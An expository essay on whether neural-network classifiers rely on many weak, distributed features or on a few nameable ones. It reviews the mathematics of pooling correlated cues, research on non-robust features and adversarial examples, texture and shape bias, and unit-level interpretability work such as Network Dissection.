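# Distributed weak features in neural networks and the limits of explanation by a few human concepts

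## How many weak cues can add up to a reliable answer

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical elements joined by adjustable connections. Training on labelled examples can turn one into a very accurate classifier, a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as the animal in a photograph or the person a face belongs to. High accuracy does not show which features of the input the rule uses. People who have to rely on a classifier's decision, or defend it, often want it explained in a few familiar terms, such as stripes for a zebra. This is possible only if the decision rests on a few things that people have words for.

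A classifier can be right nearly every time by adding up hundreds of cues, each scarcely better than a coin toss, even if people have no name for any of them. Researchers disagree about how far this describes real networks. Some think networks owe much of their accuracy to faint statistical patterns that people cannot see. Others think networks learn features people could name, but pack them together so tightly that they are hard to find. There is also evidence that networks use some human concepts along with many other features. The same question arises for people, who recognise faces without being able to list the cues they used.

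A feature here is any function of the input that yields a number, such as the brightness of one pixel, the average redness of the top half of an image, or something much harder to describe. A neural network is made up of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives from other units by the strengths of the connections (their weights), adds up the results, and then usually applies a simple function to the sum (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*). The result is the unit's activation. A direction is a weighted combination of units treated as a single quantity, for example half the activation of one unit plus half that of another.

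### Averaging independent cues

Suppose the right answer, y, is either +1 or −1, and a classifier has d cues. Each cue equals ηy plus a normally distributed random error with variance 1, where η (eta) measures how informative the cue is. With η = 0.1, a cue averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1, so its distributions for the two classes overlap almost completely. Guessing the class from the sign of one such cue gives the right answer 54% of the time.

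The average of all d cues still has mean ηy, because every cue shares that mean, but the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their average has variance 1/d, and so a typical size of 1/√d. The guess is right unless this remaining error pushes the average across zero. If the errors are also normally distributed, the probability of a right answer is Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For cues of strength η = 0.1, this probability is 62% with 10 cues, 84% with 100, and 99.9% with 900.

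In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a classification task with d weak cues and one strong cue that agrees with the answer, say, 95% of the time. Each weak cue shifts toward the correct answer by an average of η standard deviations. The plain average of the weak cues passes 99% accuracy once η reaches 3/√d, which is 0.1 for nine hundred cues. If 95% accuracy is enough, a classifier can use the strong cue alone, but reaching 99% requires the weak ones.

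The sum assumes that the classifier already knows the sign of each cue, meaning which way it points, but the classifier has to learn this from examples. By the same formula, the chance of getting a cue's sign right from n labelled examples is Φ(η√n), so a hundred examples give the correct sign for only 84% of cues of strength 0.1. Weak cues are therefore more useful when there is a lot of data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier put weight on features only weakly correlated with the label, and that its accuracy rose as they let it use more features. They also warn that, with limited data, features of this kind can arise from noise.

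Pooling weak cues can leave a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. In this case, moving every cue by 0.2 towards the wrong answer, a fifth of its standard deviation, changes the sign of the average and cuts the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. Tsipras and colleagues use the term "non-robust features" for cues that an adversary can reverse in this way.

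### When the cues make the same mistakes

"Weakly correlated features" can mean features that are weakly correlated with the answer, which is what a small η expresses, or features that are weakly correlated with each other, so that knowing the error in one barely helps predict the error in another. A cue that is weakly correlated with the answer is of limited use alone, but combining many such cues helps when they are also weakly correlated with each other. Breiman (2001) makes the same distinction in *Random Forests*, where the error of a forest of decision trees depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them.

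Let every pair of errors have correlation r. The sum of d errors then has variance d + d(d − 1)r, where the first term comes from the errors one at a time and the rest from the pairs. Dividing by d² gives the variance of the average, (1 + (d − 1)r)/d. The signal is still η, so the accuracy becomes

Φ( η√d / √(1 + (d − 1)r) ).

For cues of strength η = 0.1 this works out as follows.

| Number of cues | Independent errors (r = 0) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
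|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% | 62% |
| 900 | 99.9% | 83% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 84% | 62% |

A correlation of r = 0.01 between cues lowers the accuracy of nine hundred cues from near-certainty to 83%. The effect is this large because (d − 1)r grows with the number of cues, d. Once it is much larger than 1, further cues add to the signal and to the shared error in the same proportion, and the accuracy settles at Φ(η/√r). The d correlated cues are equivalent to d/(1 + (d − 1)r) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/r, which is 100 when r is 0.01 and 10 when r is 0.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, state the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

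So the claim that no small subset of the cues is enough requires each cue to be weak and the cues' errors to be very nearly independent. If some cues are strong, a few of them may be enough. If the cues are weak but their errors are correlated, a modest sample is about as accurate as the whole collection. At r = 0.1, a hundred cues and nine hundred give the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Accuracy keeps rising into the hundreds of cues only when both conditions hold. Even then, no particular cue is indispensable. Removing any 450 of the nine hundred independent cues still leaves accuracy at 98.3%, although the classifier makes about twelve times as many mistakes.

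The r in the formula is the correlation between errors with the right answer held fixed, which is easy to confuse with the overall correlation between cues. Neuroscientists who study groups of cells call r noise correlation. *Neural population coding* separates it from signal correlation, the similarity between two cells' average responses across different stimuli. Two cues with η = 0.1 and independent errors still have a correlation of about 0.01 over all inputs, because both lean towards the right answer. That is as large as the error correlation that greatly reduced accuracy in the table. Someone who computes correlations between features without first separating the inputs by class therefore cannot tell independent errors from errors correlated enough to cause that loss.

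A single r is also too crude for most real collections of cues. Shared error reduces accuracy only when it shifts the cues in the way a change of answer would. Suppose half the cues rise when the answer is +1, the other half fall, and a common disturbance pushes all of them up together. Subtracting one half from the other removes the disturbance and keeps the signal, so nine hundred such cues with r = 0.1 give 99.9%. The formula above would have given 62%, but it applies only after one has flipped the cues so that they all point the same way. Work on brain recordings uses a general version of this condition on shared error. In *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, which covers how the hippocampus represents an animal's position, correlated noise can cap the information in a large population only if part of that noise lies along the direction in which the signal moves the responses.

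Brains do seem to have such a cap. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) asked why a trained observer, who has a great many neurons to average, often detects subtle changes only about as well as a single neuron does. They recorded pairs of neurons at the same time and found an average correlation of only 0.12, which their analysis showed was enough to substantially limit the benefit of pooling. With r = 0.12, the formula above caps the value of any number of cues at about eight independent ones.

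Later recordings from hundreds of neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of mice support the same conclusion. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports that information about the direction of a moving stimulus grows more slowly than the number of neurons. It extrapolates that tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, would be enough to recover 95% of that information. Information can therefore be spread over a whole population and still be recoverable from a fraction of it, although that fraction is still a large number of neurons.

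### A small set of what?

The average of nine hundred cues is a single number computed from the input, so it is also a feature, and a very good one. Tsipras and colleagues call it a "meta-feature". The same classifier uses nine hundred features or one, depending on whether we count the cues or their average, so the claim that "no small set of features explains the decision" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a feature.

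When researchers in this field count features, they may be counting any of at least four things. The first is properties of the input, such as particular pixels or measurements on a face. The second is units, which researchers usually test by ablation, where they remove a unit or a direction and see what the network can no longer do. The third is directions, which they often look for with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to find out what information those activations hold. The fourth is named concepts, which are properties a person can name and reliably recognise.

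These counts can differ widely for the same decision. A network could average the nine hundred cues and pass the result on as a slight change in the activation of each of two hundred units. Its decision would then depend on nine hundred input properties, two hundred units, one direction and possibly no named concept. A researcher who ablates single units would correctly report that no particular unit matters much, while another who trains a probe would correctly report that one direction carries the whole average.

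Finding a single direction that accounts for a network's output may also explain very little. A classifier that chooses between two categories typically computes one number and decides by its sign, so some direction nearly always predicts the output perfectly. Naming that direction helps explain the decision only if the name refers to something other than the category. Saying that the network called a picture a cat because its cat direction was high just restates the output.

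### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Spreading information over several units can reduce the number of units a network needs. Olah (2023) illustrates this in *Distributed Representations* with an example that Thorpe devised in 1989 for codes in the brain. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code gives each object its own unit, so it needs sixteen units, and only one is active at a time. A sparse code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight units, and a red circle activates two of them. A fully distributed code can number the objects in any order and write each number in binary. It needs only four units, but each unit is active for half of the objects and means nothing by itself.

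The choice of code affects what an investigator can find. In the sparse code, "red" is one unit. In the four-unit code, a linear probe will generally fail to find red, although the pattern as a whole identifies every red object. In the local code, a probe that adds up the units for red circle, red square and the other two red objects will detect red without error. But, as Olah remarks, it seems wrong to credit this code with a "red" feature. Nothing in it represents what the red objects have in common. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network has the concept or uses it.

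Thorpe's example also has an in-between code, where units A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Each of these units also helps represent other things, so green corresponds to the direction A + B rather than to a single unit. Olah treats this as a small case of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions.

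### Microfeatures

The idea that meaning might lie in patterns over many units, each contributing little, goes back to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain mental abilities with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local codes with distributed ones, in which a pattern over many units represents each entity and each unit helps to represent many entities. They wrote that one way to think of a memory that uses distributed codes is to treat each active unit as a "microfeature" of an item, and the connections as small plausible inferences between microfeatures.

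Hinton and colleagues used the same averaging argument to explain how such a network stores a new item without wiping out the old ones, which they called a conspiracy effect. Learning changes a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes all help the pattern being stored, so their effects add up. Some of them help an unrelated pattern and others hinder it, so their effects on that pattern mostly cancel.

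They also showed that units can form a precise code together even if each responds to a broad range of inputs. Each unit responds whenever a point falls inside its own circular zone, and the zones overlap. As the point moves along a line, the set of active units changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone, and a line crosses more edges when the zones are larger. For a feature with k dimensions, precision is proportional to the number of units multiplied by the radius to the power k − 1. Doubling the radius for a six-dimensional feature, such as an edge with a position and orientation in space, therefore makes the code 32 times as precise. This works only when few features are present at once, because the zones cannot separate features that are crowded together.

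A small simulation in the same chapter includes an early ablation experiment. The network had to turn twenty three-letter strings into arbitrary "meanings" through twenty intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit usually made errors slightly more common on several words, rather than deleting a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of some other word. Because a distributed code spreads the effects of damage in this way, ablating units one at a time can make each of them look dispensable.

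Another of their examples shows a limit of averaging. It uses the eight strings that begin with w or l, continue with i or e, and end in g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. The last letter is informative, but the first and second letters have no predictive value on their own. For example, half of the words begin with w, and so do half of the non-words. No weighting of single letters will sort the strings correctly, but adding units that respond to the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem. Because each of the first two letters has zero correlation with the answer, neither is a weak cue in the sense of the pooling formula. A table of single-feature correlations would therefore miss features like these, which are uninformative alone but form a strong feature when combined.

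Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, based a thesis about explanation on microfeatures. He proposed that the concepts people consciously use to describe a task correspond to complex patterns of activity over many units, which lie below the level of concepts and each take part in many such patterns. Each connection acts as a soft constraint that others can override, so only the whole set has any consequences. Smolensky concluded that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive processing is generally feasible only at the level of units. An account in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. It can still be useful, and Smolensky compared its relation to the unit-level account with that of classical mechanics to quantum mechanics.

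The examples in that paper are easier to interpret than its thesis suggests. A well-known model of the English past tense represents the word "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Phoneticians can think in those terms, though ordinary speakers don't. Another example subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, which together represent coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would leave different features. Smolensky concedes that proper subconceptual features would be finer than these, and that the subconceptual level seemed, for the time being, rather close in meaning to the conceptual level.

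The features were this close because modellers had borrowed them from existing theories, especially linguistic ones, and written them into the networks by hand. People could interpret these features, even though they were below the level of everyday concepts, because people had chosen them. In present-day networks, training determines the features, and Smolensky listed the principles behind such learned representations among the things still to discover. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English, learned the familiar distinction between vowels and consonants. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it represented each category with a characteristic pattern of activity across all of its hidden units, the ones between its input and its output, rather than with a single unit.

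## The view that classifiers rely on many weak features people cannot read

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its answers on labelled examples more accurate, and nothing in this process favours cues that people have words for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, which can be combined into a number in vastly more ways than there are words for what a picture shows. If many of these combinations predict the label, most of the features a network learns will have no name. An explanation in terms of ears and tails would then leave out much of what produced the decision, and a complete explanation would be very long and mostly meaningless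 to readers.

This argument needs evidence that ordinary training uses weak cues even when a strong one is available, and that real images contain predictive features that people cannot see.

### Why training uses weak cues

The first point can be stated mathematically using the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong cue matches the label y with probability p (0.95 in the earlier example) and each of d weak cues has strength η. They analysed a support vector machine, a standard method that finds a weighted sum of the cues that separates the two classes by a clear margin while keeping the weights small. The weak cues are statistically interchangeable, so the best solution gives them equal weights. If two of the weights differed, replacing both with their average would fit the data at least as well with smaller weights. The weak cues therefore act as a block. When η is 4/√d, their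 rescaled sum has a mean of 4y and a standard deviation of 1, so it almost never has the wrong sign, whereas the strong cue is wrong one time in twenty. A classifier that relied mainly on the strong cue would be penalised for those errors in training, so the method gives the block at least as much weight as the strong cue. The resulting classifier is more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, but its accuracy drops below 1% if an adversary can shift every cue by 2η.

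Adversarial training leads to the opposite choice. It repeatedly looks for the small change to each training example that does the most damage, and trains the classifier on the altered example. In this task, the resulting classifier gives the weak cues no weight and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

The same paper proves that any classifier for this task with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against an adversary who can shift each cue by 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

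The bound holds because the attack produces inputs that also occur naturally. When the strong cue is right and the adversary moves all the weak cues to the other side, the result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong cue is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier with a total error rate of 1% can get at most a fifth of them wrong. To withstand the attack, the classifier must give the answer that would be wrong for the matching natural input. It can therefore withstand the attack in at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where the strong cue is right, or 19% of all cases. Making its errors on other inputs would help it less.

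Tsipras and colleagues built this conflict between accuracy and robustness into their task, and it may not exist in real data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still finds an accurate classifier that is not robust, because its objective does not distinguish between the two classifiers.

The linear classifier that Tsipras and colleagues trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens used one weight for each of the 784 pixels. If an adversary can change every pixel by ε, using a pixel whose correlation with the label is below roughly ε does more harm than good. The standard classifier used such pixels, while an adversarially trained one put no weight on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier that withstood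 attacks even better than the adversarially trained one. Each cue is easy to describe because it is the brightness of one pixel, but the full list of weights is hard to read.

Small neural networks also use weakly correlated inputs. In *Predicting with High Correlation Features*, Arpit, Xiong and Socher (2019) created a synthetic task with 500 inputs, some almost unrelated to the label and others nearly perfect predictors of it. Both a linear model and a network with three hidden layers responded to the weakly correlated inputs unless the researchers added a penalty to suppress them.

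### Accuracy from features people cannot see

The second point, that real images contain hidden predictive features, requires a definition of such features. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and then define three properties:

- A feature f is **ρ-useful** if E[y·f(x)], the average of its product with the label, is at least ρ, for some ρ greater than zero.
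- It is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ greater than zero, if this average is still at least γ after an adversary has made the most damaging allowed change to each input.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful but the adversary can make its average product with the label negative.

In the task above, suppose there are nine hundred weak cues of strength 0.1 and an adversary who can shift every cue by 0.2. The attack reduces the strong cue's usefulness from 0.9 to 0.7, so that cue is robust. It reduces each weak cue's usefulness from about 0.1 to about −0.1, so the weak cues are non-robust.

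Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from a training set. They began with an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and treated the activations in its last hidden layer as the features it used. For each training image, they took another image at random and gradually changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the first. They gave the result the first image's label. The new image therefore had the features that the robust network used, but anything else in it came from an unrelated picture and should not have predicted the label. (This assumes that the procedure left all other features alone, which they could not check directly.)

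They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It was accurate on the original test images and kept good accuracy under attack. When they built the images with a standard network instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. So a network's vulnerability depends on which features its training data contain, as well as on the training method.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead made non-robust features the only useful ones. For each training image, they chose a target category, altered the image very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to that category, and gave it the category's label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

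They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, a dog is equally likely to get any label, so what people can see in an image doesn't predict its label. With fixed targets, what people can see is misleading. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into broad animal groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

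| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks did far better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, although a person looking at the training images would have learned nothing useful about the labels. Ilyas and colleagues note that, with random targets, a small part of the accuracy may come from robust features that the alterations also changed slightly. The fixed-target result is harder to explain this way, because the visible features in that experiment point to the wrong answer.

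Shared non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the kinds that had learned the most from these images.

They conclude from these results that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They object in particular to methods that make explanations look more sensible by building in assumptions about what an explanation should look like, because these methods can hide features the model uses. In their view, explanations can be both readable and faithful only if people train the model differently.

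The experiment with mislabelled images shows that a network can learn from non-robust features alone, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them when visible features are also available. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, so it provides a rough way to estimate that dependence.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements on five sets of medical images. Networks trained on altered images with random targets reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by roughly 2 to 12 percentage points across the five sets, including a drop from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides.

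Non-robust features therefore contributed to accuracy, but networks that made little use of them kept most of it. Relying on these features also lowered accuracy on degraded images. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the tissue slides, added noise or degraded them in other ways, the standard network's accuracy fell to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained one still reached 45.78%. These images were only 32 pixels wide, and all the networks had the same design, so the numbers may differ for larger images and newer models.

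Non-robust features may also cause errors when nobody has altered the image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard models.

### Adding up small patches

If images contain enough weak local cues, a network that only adds up evidence from small patches should be fairly accurate. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks, called BagNets, by modifying ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image). A BagNet computes 2,048 features from each patch, converts them into a score for every category, and averages the scores over all patches. It ignores where the patches are, so five unconnected wheels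 would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

Brendel and Bethge tested BagNets on 224-pixel-wide images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five. With patches 33 pixels wide, accuracy was 87.6%. With 17-pixel patches it was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

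The exact strength of the evidence in each patch mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with a one if it was above a threshold and a zero if it was below. With a suitable threshold, accuracy stayed within three or four percentage points of the original. We would expect this if the decision depends on how many patches contain evidence for a category rather than on any single patch.

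Some ordinary networks behave similarly. VGG-16, another convolutional network, scored 90.1% on normal images and 79.4% on versions that kept the local patterns but scrambled the overall shapes. People found the scrambled versions much harder to recognise. Masking one part of an image also affected VGG-16 nearly the same amount whether or not parts more than 30 pixels away were visible. Brendel and Bethge suggest that networks of that time based their decisions on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities". The evidence is weaker for the deeper, more accurate networks they tested, in which distant parts of an image interacted more.

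BagNets give less support to the claim that people cannot read the features. Brendel and Bethge designed them to be easier to explain, by letting anyone look up which patches contributed to a decision. Many of the most influential patches show recognisable things, such as a flamingo's beak, the printed text on a book jacket, or the place where a groom's suit meets his neck. The network often identifies the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold up a tench for the camera. These cues are local, and some are poor reasons for the answer, but people can name them.

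### Texture and shape in older and newer networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and networks classify images whose shape and texture point to different answers, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images with a program that redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. People and networks sorted the images into sixteen categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and VGG-16 17.2%.

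BagNets suggest that networks prefer texture because local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on these images, scored 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The same ResNet-50 then chose shape 81% of the time on the images whose shape and texture indicated different categories. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on which cues predicted the category in the training images. This supports the view that networks use whatever cues predict the category, although people can easily recognise and name a texture such as elephant skin.

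In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that even these older networks did not prefer texture. They found several problems with the original test. The supposed textures also contained colours and bits of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's shape, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

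Burgert and colleagues instead removed one type of information at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape with a 6-by-6 grid. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping most edges. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
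|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced that dependence, and CLIP's results were close to people's. However, some other networks kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. These tests are imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces.

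In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found the original images unreliable, because people often disagreed about which textures they showed. The standard score also fails to distinguish a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures from one that recognises 80% and 20%. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original test but 0.49 on new images that show shape and texture separately (0.5 means no preference). OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on much larger image collections, consistently preferred shape. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better at using both cues.

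Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about images, seem to rely even more on shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that they are more shape-biased than the image-processing networks inside them, and that prompt wording can shift this bias. The strong preference for texture reported in 2018 therefore describes many current vision models poorly.

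Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, had no significant effect on networks' preference between shape and texture and did not make them better at using either cue. A network could therefore prefer shape and still get part of its accuracy from non-robust features that people cannot see.

### Unreadable features can be strong and few

An explanation can fail because it is too long or because its terms mean nothing to the reader, and either problem can occur without the other. A BagNet adds up evidence from a long list of image patches, but people can recognise many of them. A classifier could also rely on a few strong features that people cannot read.

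The experiment with mislabelled images does not rule out the possibility that there are only a few non-robust features, because it measures only how well they work together. On CIFAR-10, ten faint patterns, one for each category, could in principle give the same accuracy as thousands of weaker ones.

Under the definition, a non-robust feature can also be strong. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the best single feature is the average of nine hundred weak cues, and it is non-robust. Its usefulness is about 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the strong cue, but the adversary can reduce it to about −0.95.

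Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, looked for individual features of this kind in image data. They used the mathematical result that an extremely wide network trained in very small steps is equivalent to a kernel machine, which classifies a new input by comparing it with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The kernel machine's output can be split exactly into a sum of features, and each one can be tested alone for accuracy and robustness. The features that accounted for most of the similarity between training images tended to be robust, and the network learned them first. Some of the others were useful on ordinary images but failed almost completely under attack.

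In *Kernels, Data & Physics*, Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) describe individual non-robust features that are very accurate at telling cars from aeroplanes but look like random patterns to a person. It is less certain that ordinary networks contain the same features, because their measure of similarity changes rapidly early in training, while in the idealised version it stays fixed.

Not every adversarial example depends on a useful hidden feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. So even if a tiny change can fool a network, its normal accuracy may not depend on features people cannot see.

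Some unreliable features, such as colour, are easy to name. Arpit and colleagues use "non-robust" more loosely, for cues that may not predict the label outside the training data. They trained networks on handwritten digits whose colours were related to the correct answer. With several standard training methods, the networks scored nearly 100% on new digits coloured in the same way. They did little better than chance when the colours no longer depended on the digit, so almost all of their accuracy had come from colour.

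## The view that networks learn nameable features and pack them together

Researchers studying the parts of trained networks have often found features they could name, such as curves, wheels and dogs' heads. Some believe that people could describe most of what a network computes this way if they divided the network into the right parts. They first looked for those parts among single units, but many units responded to several unrelated things. So they proposed that features are directions in the space of unit activations, and that a network fits many features into a limited number of units by letting them overlap. If so, a decision can involve hundreds of units and still depend on a few nameable features.

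### Single units as detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights between these features form circuits that people can read as algorithms, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They defined a feature as a direction, but most of their examples were single units in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

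Their most thoroughly tested example is a family of units that detect curves. Each unit responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the units cover every orientation. The photographs that activated a unit most strongly contained the expected curve. When the researchers rotated one of these photographs, the unit's activation faded and the next unit in the family became active. Units in later layers used the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set weights by hand to detect curves the way they thought the network did, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

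Researchers could also work out how some circuits detect whole objects. One unit detects cars by giving positive weight to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Another circuit processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths that suppress each other, then combines them in units that respond to heads facing either way.

Some of the units detected things the researchers had not expected. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. This property is easy to describe once someone has pointed it out, so a feature can be nameable even if nobody has named it yet. A search limited to familiar concepts would miss such features.

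Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had already developed a way to score units automatically. They assembled images in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared this mask with the area that people had marked for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

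IoU = (area in both the mask and the concept) / (area in either one)

Network Dissection scored how well each unit matched each concept. It divided the area where the unit's strong activations overlapped the concept by the total area the two covered, after summing both areas over all the relevant images. A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04. Early layers mostly contained detectors for colours and textures, while later layers had more for objects and parts.

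To check the labels, they asked people to judge units in an AlexNet they had trained to recognise places. For 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a description that another person had written. For those 194 units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions do. They applied a random rotation to the layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. A network can undo the rotation in its next layer, so its accuracy need not change. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, so meaningful concepts were much more common along single units than along random directions.

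### Objections to single units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, considers these matches weak. A unit needs an overlap of just 4% to count as a detector, and the best examples in the paper reach only about 30%. In ResNet, the network with the most detectable concepts, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold, and up to 37 units match "airplane".

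The scores somewhat understate the overlap between units and concepts. If a unit's mask and a concept cover equal areas, a score of 0.30 means that 46% of each overlaps the other, and 0.04 means 8%. The mask's fixed size also limits the score. A unit that responded only to a concept covering 2% of all pixels could score at most 0.25, because its mask covers just 0.5% of them. A randomly placed mask would typically score no more than 0.005 on any one concept, though choosing the best of 1,200 concepts makes chance matches more likely. After the random rotation, the layer still matched a fifth as many concepts as before. A score just above 0.04 is therefore some evidence that a unit and a concept are connected, but not that the unit responds only to that concept. Bau and colleagues used the threshold to compare networks, and report that the ranking was stable when they changed it.

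A unit can also match a concept without contributing much to the decision. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) by removing units one at a time. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

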